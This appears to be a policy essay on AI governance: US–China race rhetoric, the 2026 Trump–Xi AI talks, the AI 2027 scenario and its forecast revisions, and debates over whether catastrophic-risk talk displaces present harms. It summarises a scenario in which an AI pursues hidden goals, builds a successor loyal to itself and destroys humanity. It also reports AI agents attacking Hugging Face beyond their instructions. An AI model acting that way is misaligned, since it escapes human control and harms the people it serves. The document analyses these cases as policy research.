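This is a good argument against the view that the race is only talk, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not hold that view. Their argument matters most when a rival's aims are still unsettled. If American politicians say that whoever gets superintelligence first will make the rules for everyone else, Chinese leaders have a reason to want it even if they had not planned to build it. The effect of such speeches is hard to establish because Beijing has also had to respond to export controls, which would probably have alarmed it even without the speeches.

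### What China wants

Representative Jill Tokuda reminded the hearing that China aims to become the world leader in AI by 2030. That goal fits Beall's first race, for economic and military advantage, but it does not show that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else.

The evidence at the hearing for the stronger claim was weak. Beall recalled that a popular book on machine learning, *The Master Algorithm*, was on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a New Year's address in 2018. He took this as a sign that China's leaders were serious about AI. It may have been, but it isn't evidence of their views on superintelligence. Mahnken called China a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions. If he is right, China's pace depends partly on how fast the United States moves.

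Mahnken also wrongly suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. Chinese scientists had been raising such concerns for years.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

At the hearing, Clark said China was multiple years from matching the Taiwanese and Dutch companies that lead in advanced chips and the machines that make them. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither man is a neutral source, and neither gave a measurement. China also gets some American chips illegally. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers brought in about 100,000 advanced AI chips in 2024, worth around $2 billion.

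China has the advantage in electricity, which data centres need in enormous quantities. Torres said that China added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, while the United States added a little over 50. The 2013 model reduces each side's capability to one number, which doesn't describe either country well.

If the American lead in chips is many years long, the United States has time for more precautions, which is the opposite of the usual conclusion from the race. A leader has to drop precautions only when its rival is close behind. Politicians who say both that China is far behind and that there is no time for safety are describing the race in two incompatible ways.

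They could answer that China can catch up in models without catching up in chips, by distilling stronger American models. In 2025, Moolenaar accused DeepSeek of doing this. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

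The dispute shows another weakness in the race model, in which one team's progress does not help its rivals. With distillation, every improvement in an American AI model gives Chinese companies something better to copy. Faster American progress would then help China too, and protecting the AI models might do more to preserve the American lead than improving them faster.

The American side also consists of several teams, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a victory over China would not end the competition among them. In the table, going from two teams to five at full enmity raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent when every team's capability is known.

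### The talks of 2026

In September 2026 Xi visited Washington, and the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both sides confirmed the channel but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

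According to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). These diplomatic statements prove little about what China is building, but they show that its government is willing to discuss the risks with its main rival.

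Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This fits Kalish's thesis that rivalry between great powers limits safety policy. But in the same month Trump agreed to the incident channel, and Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

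Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he described a narrower promise that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

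Bessent insisted that this understanding had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

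## The AI 2027 scenario and its readers in government

The race between the United States and China is also central to the plot of *AI 2027*, a story of about 50 pages that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put online in April 2025. Unlike the formal race models, it features a fictional leading company in each country, describes events month by month, and has superintelligence arrive by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, read the story.

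### A story with two endings

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and he now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. His co-authors on AI 2027 include Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in RAND's forecasting programme, and Thomas Larsen, who had worked at MIRI and founded the Center for AI Policy. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

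In the story, an American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its models take over the programming and then the research, and China steals one of them. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that the newest model has goals of its own, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on for fear of China, and the model builds a successor loyal to itself, which eventually destroys humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans bring the model under control and merge their leading projects, and people survive.

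The writers began with the first few months, then kept adding what they thought most likely to come next until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started over. They wrote the race ending first, and added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and said that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them.

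### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

The scenario's dates depend mostly on when AI can take over programming inside an AI company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" might arrive. It defines this as a system that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every human engineer.

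The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then checked which ones AI models could complete. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a chosen success rate. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

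Jurkovic and Lifland then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years to allow for the gap between METR's tests and real work. A month and a half of work is about a thousand times as long as 15 minutes, or ten doublings, which at 4.5 months each take until the end of 2028.

Several further assumptions changed that date. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40 to 45 percent probability that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, in which case ten doublings would take 29 months and end in August 2027. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up the research, which brings the date further forward. They added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they release. Finally,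 they ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs from ranges, which produced a spread of dates.

The second method started from a test of AI research skills called RE-Bench and added estimates of the time needed to get from there to real work. Each forecaster also gave an overall judgment that allowed for things outside the models:

| Median date for a superhuman coder (April 2025) | Time-horizon method | RE-Bench method | Overall judgment |
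|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Forecasters from the company FutureSearch | not used | 2032 | 2033 |

The ranges were very wide. Lifland's overall judgment left a 10 percent chance that it would take until after 2050.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model and its code. He objected mainly to the accelerating curve, in which each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length by the end of 2028, regardless of the starting point or the threshold the forecaster chooses. Another reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still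 gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035.

The physicist also drew a different accelerating curve that fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. It put the time horizon at a few months in 2030, by which time the other curve had already gone to infinity. There were too few data points to tell which curve was better.

Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the idea behind it. He argued that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, so later doublings should come more easily. He still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, with a chance above 10 percent even without the built-in acceleration. That opinion is defensible, but it is much weaker support than a reader would expect from a forecast with its own code and research supplements.

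Lifland accepted several other points and paid the critic $500. A graph the team had circulated as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model. The team had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses instead. He had already revised the model in May, which moved his two medians to 2029 and 2030.

The team also later found a bug in the program. It estimated how much AI would be speeding up research halfway between the present (1.1 times the normal rate) and the arrival of a superhuman coder (8.5 times). The program gave 3.06 instead of 1.87, which made the median date about nine months earlier.

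In December 2025 the team replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two using Lifland's median settings. The old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from expecting less help from AI before a superhuman coder arrives. The other three came in roughly equal parts from revised estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. The team said these improvements in modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

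### The year in the title

The most likely year for an event can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and the rest to later decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50 percent until 2029.

The team set its story in 2027, which it then considered the most likely year, but its median forecasts were somewhat later. The April supplement gave those medians, but many people read only the story, or only its title, and took 2027 as the date the authors expected. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note explaining the difference to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". Vance had read the scenario about six months before the note appeared.

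### How the predictions have done

Unlike most models that experts have given to officials, *AI 2027* includes dates, so its predictions can be graded. Its authors did this in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
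| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent depends on how the graders averaged. They grouped the predictions by subject first, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Without the grouping, the average would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent. The mistaken graph also mattered, because METR's time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April model that matched the story, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote the review, raised the overall figure to about 75 percent in July.

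Outsiders reached similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from the autumn of 2025, estimated that events were running about a month behind the scenario. *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* found that most of the predicted capabilities were arriving late, but the predicted developments in security and government were arriving early. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, something an AI in the scenario does not do until early 2027.

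These are good results for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction, but they mostly cover the easy part of it. The predictions for 2025 concerned test scores, revenue and clumsy AI assistants, while the story's warning depends on the goals a much more capable AI would have and whether anyone would notice them. Scoring "pace" also assumes that events are following the same path as the story, only more slowly.

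### Whether detail helps or misleads

Kokotajlo argues that detailed scenarios expose problems that vague plans hide, and let people say exactly where they disagree. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he said that many plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody works out, year by year, what following them would involve. A scenario he wrote in 2021 anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, although it got many other things wrong.

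The case against scenarios is that each added event makes a story less likely, while readers tend to find it more likely. If ten developments must happen in sequence, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was in the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a higher probability.

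The way the team wrote *AI 2027* makes it easy to overestimate how likely the whole story is. Choosing the most likely next step each time can produce a story that is more likely than any other equally detailed one but still very improbable as a whole. The team knew this and said it was depicting one of many possible futures. But a busy official will remember the theft of the model and the split in the story, and probably not the range of dates in the supplement. Several scenarios with different causes and dates would have guarded against this better than a disclaimer, and the team has since begun to vary its dates.

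### What Vance took from it

In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, that he had "actually read the paper". Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance said. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

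One critic took the vice-president's answer as proof that the scenario had failed as a warning. The critic argued that most of the text is a thriller about an arms race, and that it makes safety and an American victory look like the same thing because the Chinese AI is never safe and the American one might be. A defender replied that Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, and that by this standard, a vice-president who did not immediately dismiss a pause had understood the danger of losing control.

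Vance's interview with Douthat gives some support to two readings. The scenario may have changed his mind about losing control of AI, or he may have found in it what he already believed about China. He accepted the question's premise that AI might escape control, and he said China was the obstacle to doing anything about it. But he had already been talking about an arms race before Douthat asked, so he may not have got that idea from the scenario. We would need to know what he thought before he read it to tell which reading is right.

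### A plan instead of a forecast

The team next tried to answer roughly the question Vance had raised about China. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, another year-by-year story, but this one written as a recommendation. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan calls for the United States, China and other powers to agree on a "verified slowdown" and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Kokotajlo described five alternative plans in comments to Lawfare. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C is to give up a few months for safety while staying ahead of China. Plan B is to also slow China down against its will, through export controls, hacking or even military strikes. Plan S is to shut development down. Plan A is to continue development in the open. New training and research would take place in data centres where inspectors from several countries would make sure that all activity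 was logged and published. Centres used only to answer customers' questions would stay private, and limits on the connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training.

If the deal collapsed after years of building, the world would have far more computing power for a sudden race. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make research three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. Under the plan, the countries would therefore place new data centres where their rivals could destroy them.

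He ranks the dangers differently from the lawmakers. He puts loss of control first, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs and, last, terrorists with biological weapons, which come first in the European code and the Californian law. He also told Lawfare he regretted that the plan, in its story, has nothing important happen at home until Washington has a deal with Beijing. He now thinks that serious domestic rules would make a deal easier to get.

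On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo took a more modest version to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he asked for much more openness from AI companies and for them to use less of their computing power on AI research, perhaps 10 percent instead of about half. He relied less on a story this time. That summer a group of about a thousand OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he used the attack to show that AI systems already do things they know to be outside their instructions.

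Vance's remark is evidence of the first of the four levels of influence, that an official read the model. The testimony put Kokotajlo's proposals on the Senate record, but in his own words rather than a senator's. Neither links the AI Futures Project to a law or executive order in the way that RAND's written drafts link RAND to Biden's order. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles a small part of Plan A. The resemblance is weak evidence of the plan's influence, because rival powers had hotlines long before it.

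### The forecasts of November 2026

The team's forecast dates had been moving earlier for most of the year. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median had moved later by January, to late 2029, and Lifland's to early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding forward to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because METR's time horizon was now doubling about every four months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew what horizon would count as full automation. They switched to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

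The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They used the term for AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

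Their main evidence was a report that METR had published five days earlier. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the forecasts, explains that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to its staff and internal data. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests. It guessed that AI now caused about 80 percent of the extra speed. The forecast builds on both figures:

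speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The team estimates that this is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The estimate is much better evidence than the 2025 curve, because METR measured something that had already happened inside a leading company. It is still fragile, since the 1.9 became anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were. At 1.1, with the same 80 percent, the speed-up due to AI almost disappears. METR called the 80 percent a guess, and it removed from the public version the evidence that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. The forecast does not depend on this estimate alone, because several simpler extrapolations, not all based on METR's figures,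 also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The year in the title has thus become the year the authors expect. But six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had told the senators that he saw about a 50 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, and that is the figure in the hearing record.

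## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces other risks

The senators who heard Kokotajlo in September 2026 could have spent that time on hiring software, deepfakes or chatbots for children. Many critics of the AI safety community believe that such choices accumulate, and that talk of catastrophe takes attention from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

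The displacement claim is that bias, surveillance and job losses get less attention than they would if fewer people talked about catastrophe. A list of neglected harms does not prove this, because legislators and funders neglected many of those harms before anyone in government had heard of existential risk.

The claim also comes in several versions. People may worry less about bias after reading about extinction. Editors may give catastrophe the space they would have given to surveillance. Funders may pay for research on runaway AI instead of discrimination, and legislators may write laws about runaway AI and never get to discrimination. Any of these could happen without the others. A person can worry more about every risk at once, but a newspaper, a foundation and a parliament have limited space, money and time, though what they drop to make room for catastrophe may have nothing to do with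 AI.

### Whether existential risk serves the industry

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, thinks attention to catastrophe does displace other risks and that AI companies profit from this. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the American cigarette companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by advertising enormous future dangers, which makes present ones look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds after she quoted the extinction statement, and says she pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later.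 He doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

His colleagues Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but object to weighing them by multiplying their probability by the number of possible future lives. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1 percent risk of extinction counts as ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and outweighs any case of discrimination. They also think longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cope with a crisis. They add that extinction is a convenient risk for investors, because it threatens profits only in a scenario where profits would no longer matter.

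The point about calculation applies to strict longtermists, but many people who fear AI expect a catastrophe within a few years and are thinking of themselves and their children. The point about motive fits some of the executives who signed the extinction statement better than it fits how companies acted when legislators took up the same fears. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier models after opposing similar efforts. Kayser-Bril could reply that talk of extinction is useful to a company only until somebody legislates on it. That may be so, but it would make such talk a risky strategy. His timing is also imprecise, since the Commission's main proposal for loosening the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after von der Leyen's speech.

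People on the other side think concerns about different risks tend to grow together. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concedes that concern about one risk sometimes distracts from another, but advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. One plausible mechanism is that somebody who learns that developers cannot fully explain what their models do has a reason to worry about both a hiring tool and a superintelligence, and might want independent audits of both.

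### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. They took the headlines from real articles and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

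The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Scale | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

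Distraction would show up as negative numbers in the last three rows. The only one is from the second experiment, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It disappeared in the larger third experiment. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

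These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants saw a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure. They also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, which would have forced participants to choose between risks, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

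The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk, did make people choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

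Their abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But in the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The method measures only which messages people prefer, so it cannot show how many would sign a petition or call a representative.

This is not the result one would expect if attention to catastrophe had displaced concern about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues propose campaigning on these more popular worries, which they argue would create public demand for rules that also reduce the most severe risks. An AI ethics researcher might reasonably see that as a different kind of displacement, in which people with other priorities use her subject to advance them.

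### Why an experiment on readers cannot settle the rest

A legislative committee might have time for ten hearings on technology in a year. If it holds three on catastrophic risk, it has seven left, however strongly its members feel about discrimination. Those three may have replaced hearings on hiring software or on rural broadband, and asking the members to rate their concern from 1 to 10 would not reveal which.

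Hoes and Gilardi randomised what individuals read, but nobody can randomise which fellow a senator's office receives, who gets invited to a summit or what a foundation's board believes. Those things can shape an agenda without changing what any voter thinks. For example, a foundation might move its whole budget from one subject to another while public concern about both kept rising. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to agendas, funding and expertise in institutions. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

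Researchers would need records such as hearing schedules and rejected grant applications to test the institutional versions of the displacement claim, preferably from similar institutions that took up existential risk at different times. Such a study would take much longer than a survey. For now, the available evidence is mostly counts.

### The share of the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that described harm from AI. Of the six categories they sorted the harms into, risks to society were the most common and existential risk came fifth, ahead of only environmental risk. Paywalls and dead links kept them from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted, so the order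 might differ in the full coverage.

Coverage of danger also grew overall. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language about danger in 37.7 percent of articles on AI before ChatGPT and 44.8 percent afterwards, and the share containing warnings tripled. Many of the articles referred to "AI risks" without naming any. When total coverage is growing, stories about extinction can increase without replacing stories about surveillance. But neither study compared outlets that covered extinction with outlets that did not, so both could have missed some displacement.

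### What experts worry about, and what they leave out

Officials who ask experts about AI will hear a more varied list of risks than the quarrel between the two communities suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, assuming nobody took extra precautions. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

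| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The top five risks are practically tied, and they include both dangers that the AI safety community emphasises and others that the AI ethics community has written about for years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction, and a financial loss alone could meet it.

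Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns. Cyberattacks and weapons came first with 26.8 percent, only about twice the 12.5 percent that each risk would have received if the experts had chosen at random. The researchers warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, and that people may be especially worried about their own speciality. This makes the percentages doubtful but matters less for the mix of risks, unless people with some specialities were also keener to volunteer. These experts plainly still worry about risks other than catastrophe, though a single survey cannot show what they would have worried about if the extinction statement had never appeared.

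The academic literature on existential risk is much narrower. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers, selected from 233 search results in two academic databases. Many presented AI as a rival to humans or as a mind that might become conscious. Few considered who owns the infrastructure, how people and institutions might respond, the power of big technology companies, or politics in general. The organisers at Asilomar left out some of the same things. Bareis and colleagues think this speculation hinders efforts to regulate existing harms, and they want researchers to study how AI is built into society now.

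They reviewed only peer-reviewed work, which excludes the forums and preprints where much of the AI safety community publishes. A gap in papers about extinction also does not show that anyone else stopped writing about corporate power. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 papers on AI safety with those of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers more with what future systems might do. Both groups covered transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. These shared problems make cooperation possible, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still describe the two fields as competing for attention and funding.

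### Whose money it was

Grant totals show that safety researchers have far richer donors than ethics researchers do. Whether safety funding displaces ethics funding depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Moskovitz and Tuna also fund work on global health and farm animals. If they had never heard of AI risk, they would probably have given more to those causes, but there is little reason to think they would have given more to DAIR.

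Foundations that already supported AI ethics kept funding it after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. These grants suggest that funding for AI ethics did not suddenly collapse, though they cannot rule out a slower shift away from it.

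Researchers have limited time as well as limited money. If a safety funder pays for a professor to take a semester off teaching, the professor may start working on alignment instead of fairness, even if no ethics funder has cut its budget. The clearest example of displacement comes from a public body, Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped bias in 2025 but kept loss of control. However, ministers justified the change on grounds of security, not extinction, and some of the new priorities were present harms.

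### What legislators have enacted

Since 2023, American states have passed many more laws about deepfakes and chatbots than about catastrophe. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 67 new deepfake laws that year, while the prominent laws on frontier models came from two states, California and New York. In 2026, state legislatures were most active on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), 14 states had passed laws on these or similar products by mid-year, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

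| Risk | US states | Congress | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York | No law with duties for developers | AI Act: duties for the most powerful models |
| Discrimination | A broad law in Colorado, narrower ones elsewhere | No law specific to AI | AI Act: rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| Deepfakes | 67 laws in 2025 | Take It Down Act (2025) | AI Act: labelling |
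| Chatbots and children | Two states in 2025, 14 in early 2026 | GUARD Act, approved by a Senate committee | AI Act: chatbots must disclose that they are AI |

The Take It Down Act makes it illegal to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them (Built In, 2026). The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill in April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

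These laws followed specific tragedies. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans rarely searched for "AI regulation" online, even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, until newspapers reported in August 2025 that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. In Kingdon's terms, his death did more to open a policy window than the warnings of several hundred experts.

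Counting laws somewhat overstates how much states have done about present harms. A state can ban one kind of fake image in a few paragraphs, and most such laws punish the person who misuses a tool. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an earlier count, found that 110 of 136 state laws put no duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI. This gives some support to Kayser-Bril's suspicion that companies have escaped responsibility for present harms. The numbers do not support his explanation, because companies have mostly escaped duties concerning catastrophe as well.

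Rules against discrimination have fared worst, and here too the known obstacles are something other than attention to catastrophe. Colorado passed the broadest American law on the subject in 2024. Legislators postponed it until June 2026, and a federal magistrate judge froze its enforcement in April 2026. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes an order by President Trump that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In Europe, the duties for the most powerful models already apply, while the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that companies needed simpler rules. People who fear extinction had little to gain from delaying rules on hiring software, so the fact that catastrophic risks got their rules first does not by itself show displacement.

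In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal government documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
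| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

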